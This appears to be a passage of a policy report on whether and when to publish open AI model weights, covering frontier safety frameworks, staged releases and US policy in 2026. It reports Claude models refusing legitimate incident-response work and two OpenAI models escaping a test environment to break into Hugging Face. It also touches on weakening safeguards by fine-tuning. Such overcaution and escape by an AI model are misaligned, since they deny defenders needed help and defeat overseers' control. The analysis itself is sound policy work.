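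A marginal-risk test would have given a less clear answer. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that usually hold attackers back. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological tasks, while the best open model scored 56.3. The two tied at 92.0 on tasks involved in carrying out an attack. Muse Spark was ahead only on the chemical tasks, by 66.7 to 53.3. A developer that looked only at added risk would have found little reason to withhold the weights on biological grounds, while the fixed threshold gave Meta a strong one.

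For cyber, by contrast, Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" because it solved none of the ten scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench and 65.4% of the Cybench challenges on the first attempt, against a reported 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable, but only for use within Meta AI. The safeguards included trained refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta also said at launch that it watched live traffic for unexpected problems. None of this monitoring would work on a downloaded copy. Muse Spark's 98.0% score on BioTIER also came from a test of the whole deployed system, not the model alone. So Meta had not shown that the weights were safe to publish.

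Meta's report on the next version, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), says that staff could not rule out a "high" pre-safeguard rating for either chemical and biological risk or cyber risk. A month later, Meta said it planned to openly release the weights of the following version, Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune reported that the announcement came with an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

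| Date in 2026 | Event | Published rating before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model | Chemical and biological: probably "high". Cyber: "moderate or lower" |
| 9 July | Meta publishes its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1 | "High" not ruled out for chemical and biological, or for cyber |
| 10 August | Meta says it plans to open Muse Spark 1.2 | None with the announcement |
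| 15 October | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open | None in the announcement |

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, two versions after the April model, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it had additional safety training because of the risks of open weights. Meta also judged it under a new document, the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*, and wrote that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

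The additional safety training alone can't explain the decision, at least under the framework Meta used in April. Under that framework, Meta normally rates a model before applying safeguards, so training it to refuse more requests would not change the rating. The training could reduce the remaining risk only if it still worked after someone retrained the model.

Meta could have reached its decision in three other ways. Version 1.2 might have scored lower than 1.1 on the dangerous tasks, which would be unusual for a newer model but possible if Meta had removed hazardous material from the training data. The safety training might have survived serious attempts to undo it. Or the new framework might have set different thresholds. Readers could tell which of these happened if the announcement had included a rating before safeguards and the results of trying to remove those safeguards.

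Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the threshold delayed the release. Meta published Muse Spark Open just over six months after the closed launch of Muse Spark. By then it had newer models, which it had not committed to opening. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that on 12 October the company had still not said what it would do with its stronger Muse Wonder. A company that kept its newest models closed for commercial reasons and opened older ones later would produce the same sequence of releases. Outsiders can tell a stop condition from a business plan only if the developer publishes the finding that caused the halt.

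### Are the thresholds too vague to bind?

Critics of these frameworks say, with good reason, that a company can interpret its thresholds however it likes. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as "a material factor in a given outcome" but doesn't define "material". Google DeepMind's "severe scale" is similarly vague. Meta also chooses its tests according to the model and the latest research instead of using a fixed set. This lets it replace tests that go out of date, which happens quickly, but a developer could also choose easier tests without breaking any rule.

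The thresholds have had some use despite their vague wording. Meta twice found that it could not rule out "high" for its own models, and it published both findings. It reached them because its staff treat a model as above the threshold unless they can show that it is below. This rule matters more than the definition of "substantially contribute", because it makes doubt about the wording count against release. It only works if staff are candid about their doubts.

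More precise tests also help. It is easier to settle whether a model broke into a simulated company without setting off an alarm than whether it contributes substantially to cyberattacks, which a developer can dispute for months. Precise tests are harder to design in biology because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make and release a pathogen. Testers therefore have to infer the danger from knowledge tests, laboratory exercises with harmless materials, and expert judgement.

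With outside assessors, the company could no longer interpret its own rule, but the assessors may disagree with each other. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked mainly at language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance. Both concluded that AI could not yet fully automate making a biological weapon, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. A developer that could choose between the two could in effect choose its threshold. An outside assessment therefore needs to specify the attacker, the tools and the required evidence before it starts.

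Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to work with specialists in each field on the thresholds and test methods. National security agencies could supply classified information, which the institutes would turn into guidance without revealing the details. Özcan and colleagues also point to the UK AI Security Institute's use of safety cases, in which a developer makes a specific safety claim and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. For an open release, the claim might be that no attacker with a stated budget could retrain the model to pass Meta's network test. An assessor could then challenge that claim directly.

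### Can the company just move the threshold?

A precise threshold is still a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it before the next release. Meta wrote in its first framework that it expected to update the document, and it used three differently named frameworks between February 2025 and October 2026. In the first, the headline instructions were to stop development of a "critical" model and not to release a "high" one. In the second, the instructions became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". This changed the default from halting to going ahead, but the practical change is smaller than it looks, because the first framework also allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate".

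Some revision is necessary. The second framework contains far more detail about cyber tests and the retraining of open weights, and a ban on changes would have blocked those improvements. Meta promises to justify and log each change. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a materially changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days. This lets outsiders see that a threshold has changed, but it doesn't prevent a company from changing it shortly before a release that the old threshold would have blocked.

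A developer could close that gap by judging each open release under both the framework in force when it started testing the model and any newer one. If the results differed, the stricter one would apply. Meta could have removed much of the doubt about Muse Spark Open by publishing ratings under both of its 2026 frameworks.

Changing who makes the decision would help more. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, assign a model's risk level, and either can approve its deployment. Under its framework, Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate", and Apollo Research did test Muse Spark, but Meta has not given any outsider the power to block a release. A reasonable minimum for open weights would be an independent assessor who can raise the company's risk rating but not lower it. The company could still be more cautious than the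 assessor, but it could not publish the weights on its own judgement alone.

Only a law would prevent the company from changing the threshold itself. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. It exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks even if it publishes the weights.

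A developer can't reinterpret that number or revise it before a launch. But it measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. A small model with good training data on virology might fall below the threshold, while a much larger one with little dangerous knowledge would exceed it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must assess and reduce risk, but isn't automatically barred from publishing the weights. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets a level of biological or cyber ability at which publication becomes illegal.

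A capability threshold in law would need revision too, since a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones in 2026 may be far too easy or too narrow two years later. Legislators could write the dangerous outcome into law, such as a model enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon, and let a safety institute choose and update the tests. The institute would have to make any changes publicly and for every developer at once, so that no company could time a change to suit its own release. It would also need staff who can retrain and attack very large models, and early access to weights that developers guard closely.

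## Widen access only as defences improve

A fixed capability threshold leads to the same release decision however well people can defend themselves. Suppose a model can break into any computer that runs an outdated version of a common web server, and 1,000 hospitals use that server. If 400 of them have not installed the latest security update, publishing the model's weights endangers those 400. Three months later, when most have updated, publishing the same weights might endanger only 50.

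On this view, a developer has to judge both the model and ecosystem readiness, meaning how well defenders, institutions and infrastructure can withstand misuse. The developer widens access in stages, uses the early stages to help defenders prepare, and publishes the weights once the defences are good enough. A competitor's release could end a pause under a marginal-risk rule but not under this one, because the hospitals would still need the update.

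Readiness can also get worse, because new software has new flaws and anyone with a copy of the model can use it to search for them. Hospitals that had fixed every known flaw by the day of release would still have to fix new ones before attackers used them, for as long as the model was in circulation.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a one-sentence prompt with several paragraphs of plausible news. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It released the model's four sizes one at a time over nine months, starting with the smallest.

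| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | An explanation of why it was withholding the larger sizes |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for training detectors and studying bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on its findings |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Each of these stages released a larger model, whereas most staged releases today change who can use a model and how. Anyone could download each size once it was out, so OpenAI could not withdraw it, but could use what it learned from the smaller models to decide whether to release the larger ones. It also gave a few research groups early access to the larger models under legal agreements.

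In May 2019 OpenAI listed what it was watching between release stages, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this took, signs of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It set no threshold for any of these that would stop the next release.

By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A team at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and shown that it could produce new propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had found people discussing misuse on online forums, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. It had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text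 about 95% of the time.

OpenAI then published the full model. It wrote that it was more inclined to do so because the model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous size's, and that the weights would help others work on detection. Other organisations had already released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

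The detector's accuracy was the closest measure of whether defences were ready, and it was too low. Suppose that 1 in 100 articles on a website comes from GPT-2, and that the detector is right 95% of the time for both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be by people. OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. If release had required adequate detection, the full model would have stayed closed.

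The search for misuse was also weak evidence, because a government running a propaganda campaign would have no reason to discuss it on a public forum. GPT-2 has done little documented harm, so the decision to publish was probably right. But later developers can learn little from the episode about when to stop a release, because OpenAI never said what result would have led it to stop.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it offered the model through an API with a waiting list, which it dropped in late 2021. People now also call this kind of gradual opening "staged release", often for models whose weights the developer never intends to publish. Experience with hosted models is useful for the early stages of an open release, but it doesn't help much with the last stage, releasing the weights, which the developer can't undo.

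### The Thinking Machines plan

Axios notes that Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines, was working at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Her company's July 2026 plan combines the open weights of 2019 with the hosted stages used in later releases. Each stage before publication has a specific purpose.

| Stage | Purpose | Example that Thinking Machines gives |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access for defenders | Find weaknesses, patch systems and anticipate misuse | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview |
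| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws |
| White-box access for vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become | Researchers with open weights found that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer |
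| Monitored access for the public | See how people misuse the model while the provider can still step in | None |

The company compares the first stage to responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can issue a patch before the public finds out. It also recognises that defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but that each widening of access lets in more people who might misuse it. The stages also can't last too long, because defenders would then be studying a model that newer ones had already surpassed.

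At each step, the company's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model may stay at one stage indefinitely, and the company could later open a model it holds back now. But the rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, or whether an inconclusive test counts for or against publication.

Thinking Machines acknowledged that it had not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what changes in capability or accessibility should pause progress, or how to measure readiness. It promised a more detailed framework on evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When the company launched its next model in November, it still referred readers to the July plan.

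Thinking Machines Lab is supporting research that could help build defences. According to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it began in August to offer researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service. One suggested project is to test whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, while barely improving offensive ones, such as exploiting flaws and evading detection. A model trained this way would help defenders more than attackers when first released. Attackers could still fine-tune a downloaded copy, so the advantage would last only if doing so were slow or expensive.

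### Inkling 2 Small, the first test of the plan

Thinking Machines first used the plan for Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model was available through Tinker with closed weights. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside organisations finished their safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

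Park's (2026) *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* reported that the weights for Inkling 2 Small were not yet on Hugging Face on 7 November. They were out by 24 November, when RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* listed speeds people had measured on their own machines, including a pair of desktop computers.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights published |
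|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | Same day |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July, as a preview | 30 July, after testing |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | Planned for the following week, and in use on home machines by 24 November |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | Same day |

The company had good reason to be more careful with Inkling 2 Small than with its earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on a general index of ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Scores rose from 5% to 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, and from 5% to 46% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of work that a model does on its own. Defences that were adequate for Inkling-Small in July might not have been adequate for its successor, launched fourteen weeks later.

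A marginal-risk test would have been less strict. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but attackers can use Chinese models too. Park notes that a recent version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 32.6 on the same index, against 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small before rounding. On each of the six coding and research tests in the launch announcement, at least one other open-weight model did better than Inkling 2 Small. These are general tests, so the results don't rule out unusual ability in hacking or biology, but they make it less likely.

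The release followed the July plan only loosely. Customers could prompt and fine-tune the model from the first day, so the company seems to have skipped the stage in which only defenders have access. It also planned to let customers download their own fine-tuned versions once it released the weights. Someone who trained a harmful variant during the hosted period could then have downloaded it, unless the company had noticed and deleted it.

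The company said it would release the weights once outsiders had finished testing the model. It did not make the date depend on how many systems defenders had patched or on what they had learned. Its stated condition also didn't include any test result that would cancel the release, and the tests were still under way at launch. A serious finding might well have led the company to change its mind. But when a developer names the week of publication before the results are in, publication becomes the default, and anyone who wants to stop it has to make the case within days.

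Two weeks later, the company published Inkling 2 Mini without a hosted stage. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a much smaller model that fits on a laptop. It solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small. Skipping the stages for a weaker model is consistent with choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. But this means the company decides case by case when to use stages, and outsiders can't predict which models will get them.

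### What readiness could mean in numbers

A stop condition based on readiness needs a measure of readiness, and for cyberattacks the most obvious one is how quickly organisations install security patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that in 2023 the first known attack on a flaw came an average of five days after the patch. The two figures cover different sets of flaws and predate the models of 2026, but small corrections would not close a gap this wide.

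Internet scans can also count how many systems remain exposed. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet every day for machines with known flaws. A developer could use such scans to check whether defenders have patched the flaws that a new model found. The scans miss computers inside private networks, including much of the equipment in hospitals and power stations, where a break-in could do the most harm.

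Detection is harder to measure. Mandiant reported that intruders in 2024 had typically spent 11 days inside a network before anyone discovered them. That figure leaves out intruders whom nobody discovered, so it could stay the same or even fall if attackers became much better at hiding. A developer would get a more reliable number by hiring a team to attack a sample of organisations, with their permission, and recording how many noticed.

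One measurable defence against biological weapons is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and many refuse orders that match. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for protein design could alter the sequences of known toxins enough to evade the screening software. The researchers had privately warned the software's makers, and after an update the software detected about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work.

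This is close to what a staged release is meant to achieve. People with early access to a dangerous method helped defenders prepare before the public heard about it. But the project took about two years from start to publication, and it covered only one kind of defence against one kind of attack.

The 97% also overstates how ready the world was, because it describes the software and not the companies that were supposed to use it. In an experiment published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Even a much better average could be misleading, because if 19 out of 20 suppliers screened perfectly, someone making a weapon could still order from the twentieth. A measure of readiness should therefore be based on the supplier that is easiest to fool.

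We have enough data on patching and DNA screening to draft a stop condition. Data on detection exists but is easy to misread. Nobody has a comparable figure for how well a country would cope once a new pathogen was spreading, which depends on vaccines, hospitals and public trust.

### Can readiness stop a release?

The version of "readiness" that Thinking Machines has published is too vague to stop a release, but a developer could make it about as precise as a capability threshold. Suppose testers find that a new model is good at discovering flaws in web servers. The developer gives hosted access to the people who maintain the 100 most widely used server programs. It keeps the weights closed until the model has gone 30 days without finding another critical flaw in those programs and an outside scan shows that at least 95% of exposed machines have the patches. If the scan shows 80%, the developer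 keeps the weights closed and has the scan repeated a month later.

These numbers are invented, but an outsider could check whether the developer had met them. The rule also includes a clear account of what would end the pause, which other stop conditions tend to lack. Defenders would know what they had to do, and the developer could help them do it.

A condition like this would still leave many people exposed. If 10 million machines run the affected programs, patching 95% of them leaves 500,000 unpatched, and some owners will never install the patches. The condition also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which no outside maintainer would have checked. An attacker who downloaded the weights could run the model on that software in private.

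The developer also can't make anyone install a patch. If it waits until every machine is patched, a few neglected ones could block the release forever. Security researchers face a similar problem when software makers are slow to fix flaws, and many set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days before publishing a flaw's details. A developer could likewise promise to publish its weights after a fixed period, whether or not defenders were ready. That would put pressure on defenders, but it would turn the stop condition into a delay. A deadline is also riskier for a model than for a single flaw, since the model may be able to find thousands of flaws.

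A deadline may be a reasonable compromise for cyberattacks, because patches usually exist and most owners eventually install them. It makes much less sense for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. People can't be protected with a software patch, and no realistic deadline would give defenders time to close every gap in DNA screening and build up vaccine production. A developer who waited until defences were ready would have to keep such a model closed for years, so in practice the rule would work much like a fixed threshold.

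Even where readiness can improve quickly, it takes time. If organisations fixed the same share of their remaining flaws each day and needed 55 days to fix half of them, they would have fixed only about 8% after one week. A week is long enough for outside testers to finish work they have already begun, which is how Thinking Machines used it for Inkling 2 Small, but defenders need longer to find flaws with the model, write patches and get them installed.

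A week of public use also reveals little about serious misuse. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to somebody planning a major attack, and 10,000 people try the model in its first week. The chance that at least one of them is an attacker is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. Even that attacker would have good reason to wait a few days for the weights. Some people had used the model before November, because Thinking Machines had put early versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha. But the company described this as a test of how well the model wrote code.

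A longer hosted stage would help only if the developer used it for work that needs the extra time. Another month of waiting would probably have achieved little for Inkling 2 Small, because other open-weight models already matched or beat it on most of the published coding tests. If a model is well ahead of everything people can download, the hosted stage should last at least as long as defenders take to patch the vulnerabilities it finds, which is months on Verizon's figures.

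## Keep weights open and act on misuse

The rules so far all let a developer withhold a model's weights before anyone has used them to do harm. Many companies and researchers think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They want publication to be the default, with restrictions only where there is good evidence of serious harm that no less burdensome measure could prevent. In the meantime, they would punish the people who misuse models and strengthen the systems those people attack.

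AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this case against precautionary limits. The essay treats risk as depending on how likely and how bad a harm would be, and on how confident people can be in both estimates. It finds that confidence too low to justify restrictions, because experts disagreed widely about losing control of AI, and AI's real effect on cyberattacks and biological weapons was still unclear. It argues that society would not accept limits on electricity or the web on such evidence, and should not accept them on AI.

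Part of that evidence is now out of date. The essay claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim has been hard to defend for hacking since April 2026, when two closed models completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The principle could still be right, but its supporters now have to explain why results like these don't meet their standard of evidence.

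### What people lose when weights stay closed

In July 2026, technology companies made the economic case for open weights in a joint letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let a startup or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one, and save expensive frontier models for the hardest tasks. Because several companies can host the same open model, a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another and keep the model, which is impossible when only the developer has the weights.

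Open weights also give users more privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines instead of sending patient records to a closed model's provider and trusting its promise to protect them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a local model keeps working when the internet connection fails and avoids delays that would be unacceptable for a search and rescue drone.

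Outside researchers can examine an open model for hidden faults without the developer's permission, and they can adapt it. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Many of these are probably minor changes that few people use, so the counts are better evidence of activity than of value.

Brookings' best example comes from computer security. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the hosting site. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. A compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, then helped the staff work out what had happened.

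A closed provider could relax its refusals for approved defenders, but a company may not have time to apply during a break-in. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping capable open models available, but weaker evidence for publishing the strongest ones, because GLM-5.2 was not among the strongest and was still good enough.

Governments have a similar interest in independence. A country that relies on closed foreign models could lose access if the provider or the provider's government cut it off, but neither could switch off a copy the country had already downloaded. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, lists France, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines as supporters of open models. NTIA also warned that hostile governments could adapt American weights for military use without the developer knowing, though it did not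 know how much this would add to what those governments could do anyway.

The broadest concern is that if capable models stay closed, a few companies will have the power to decide who may use them, for what and at what price. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of firms. The letter adds that a small number of closed models would create single points of failure.

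Open weights only partly solve this problem. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) notes that computing power, data and expertise also concentrate power. AI Frontiers concedes that frontier models are so expensive that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will give them away, and maybe only for a time. Users of open models would then depend on a few companies choosing to publish the next one.

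### Who signed the letter

The letter had 32 signers on 24 July, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). A later version has about 270. Some are nonprofits, such as the Linux Foundation, but most are companies, many of which would profit from wider use of open weights.

| Some of the signers | How open weights can help their business |
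|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | They sell chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | They rent out computers or host open models for customers |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They publish open-weight models and want others to build on them |
| Notion, Replit, Zoom | They put AI in their products and gain from cheaper models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | They invest in startups that can build on open models |
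| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | They sell protection against cyberattacks and can use open models to build it |

Nvidia has perhaps the clearest interest. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) notes that the company gains whenever more people run AI on its chips, and that it has invested about $800 million in Reflection. Nvidia also has access to policymakers. Its staff took part in White House meetings on AI testing in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its chief executive had met President Trump the week before.

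OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they sell closed models. The signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power and shared research tools. They don't ask any company to publish its best model, so OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing.

Anthropic, which sells only closed models, is not on the list. It would gain if the law restricted the free models it competes with. AI Frontiers reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for licensing of frontier developers. Both sides have financial interests, which is a reason to check the companies' factual claims but doesn't show which side is right.

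### The conditional version from 2024

In 2024, NTIA advised leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, so it wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

NTIA's *Recommendations* advise officials to prepare, for each risk, one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. The suggested indicators fall into three groups.

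- **Technical indicators:** whether a model can handle images, sound and other media, how well AI agents can act on the outside world, and how often a model invents facts or shows racial bias.
- **Social indicators:** how widely people have adopted an AI system, and how easily they can get physical materials that would make it dangerous.
- **Leading indicators:** what the best closed models can do now, and how fast open models are catching up.

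NTIA put particular weight on the leading indicators, because a restriction works best before a capability appears in an open model. If a closed model showed a dangerous capability, the government would know that open models might soon have it too. NTIA called the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway", also known as the open-closed gap. Organisations that advised NTIA in 2024 mostly estimated it at six to eighteen months.

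NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates the method with the risk that AI could help more people make a weapon. The first indicator is how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and the second is how hard the materials are to get. The table gives the responses officials would consider for each combination of the two. "Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means controlling what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on hosted fine-tuning.

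| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
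| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cases, but never when only someone with a specialised doctorate could make the weapon. It is the only option when a hobbyist could still make the weapon even though the law already controls the materials tightly.

NTIA offered the table as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts on each weapon. The table is incomplete as a stop condition because it doesn't account for testing error, doesn't specify what would end a restriction, and lets the responsible agency decide not to act. But it is more concrete than most company policies because it connects particular findings to particular responses.

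### Did the government build the monitoring?

NTIA wrote in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, does the work closest to the proposed system. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has also tested open models after publication, including DeepSeek's in 2025.

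The government has built some capacity to collect evidence, but it doesn't seem to have published a list of risks with indicators, thresholds and responses for each. Without one, outsiders can't tell what finding would change its policy. Officials may have set thresholds in secret. If so, developers can't plan around them, and the public can't tell whether a model has crossed one.

### US federal policy at the end of 2026

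As of December 2026, no federal law or published policy stops an American company from publishing a model's weights because of what the model can do. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The order requires officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

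The White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not restrict open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and had still not done so in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

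The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan who said an exempt model could still face review after a breakthrough in ability. That would be close to the conditional policy NTIA wanted, but nobody has published what would count as a breakthrough.

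The exemption also leaves a gap in NTIA's plan. Tests of closed models could serve as the leading indicators the agency wanted. But if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the framework gives officials no way to delay an open model with the same ability.

Other federal measures don't fill that gap:

- **The August technology strategy.** The White House named 15 critical technology areas, including AI, but did not mention open weights. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that the White House science office still owed a separate AI plan.
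- **The September accord.** Six AI companies agreed with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.
- **Proposals on Chinese models.** Officials have considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reported in October that there was no general ban, although bills in Congress would stop federal agencies or the military from using such models.

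On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### What would replace a halt?

People who want to keep weights open still propose ways to reduce harm. AI Frontiers proposes spreading the work among everyone who can interrupt a crime. Developers would remove dangerous material from training data, companies that run models would filter prompts and watch for abuse, banks would block suspicious payments, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA would check their customers.

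Punishing misuse works best when investigators can find the offender. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whichever model produced the image. But prosecution does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

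AI Frontiers would also accept restrictions on tools designed for crime or with no plausible lawful use. Courts and governments have already acted against software for piracy and services for laundering cryptocurrency. A model trained specifically to write ransomware could count as such a tool, but a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would not.

Safeguards on hosting services would reach many users of the largest open models, because these models need several expensive processors and many people pay a company to run them. That company can filter requests and close accounts. However, a criminal could rent machines and install the model privately, or use a smaller model at home. NTIA also raised the possibility of requiring download sites to remove restricted weights, which would slow their spread but would not remove existing copies.

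Stronger defences protect people against closed models, open models and attackers who use no AI. NTIA's suggestions include better filters for fraudulent email and limits on dangerous physical materials. But defences take time to put in place. Organisations are slow to install patches, and most DNA suppliers in the MIT experiment shipped the disguised virus fragments. A government that relies on these defences to justify publishing weights should first check that they work.

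Some supporters would also accept checks before release. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the results with a government institute and document their reasons for releasing the model. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group goes a little further with "precautionary friction", small delays and tests in proportion to the risk, combined with a general preference for openness. Its proposal is already close to a staged release, and the remaining disagreement is about what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

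### Waiting for evidence when nobody can recall the weights

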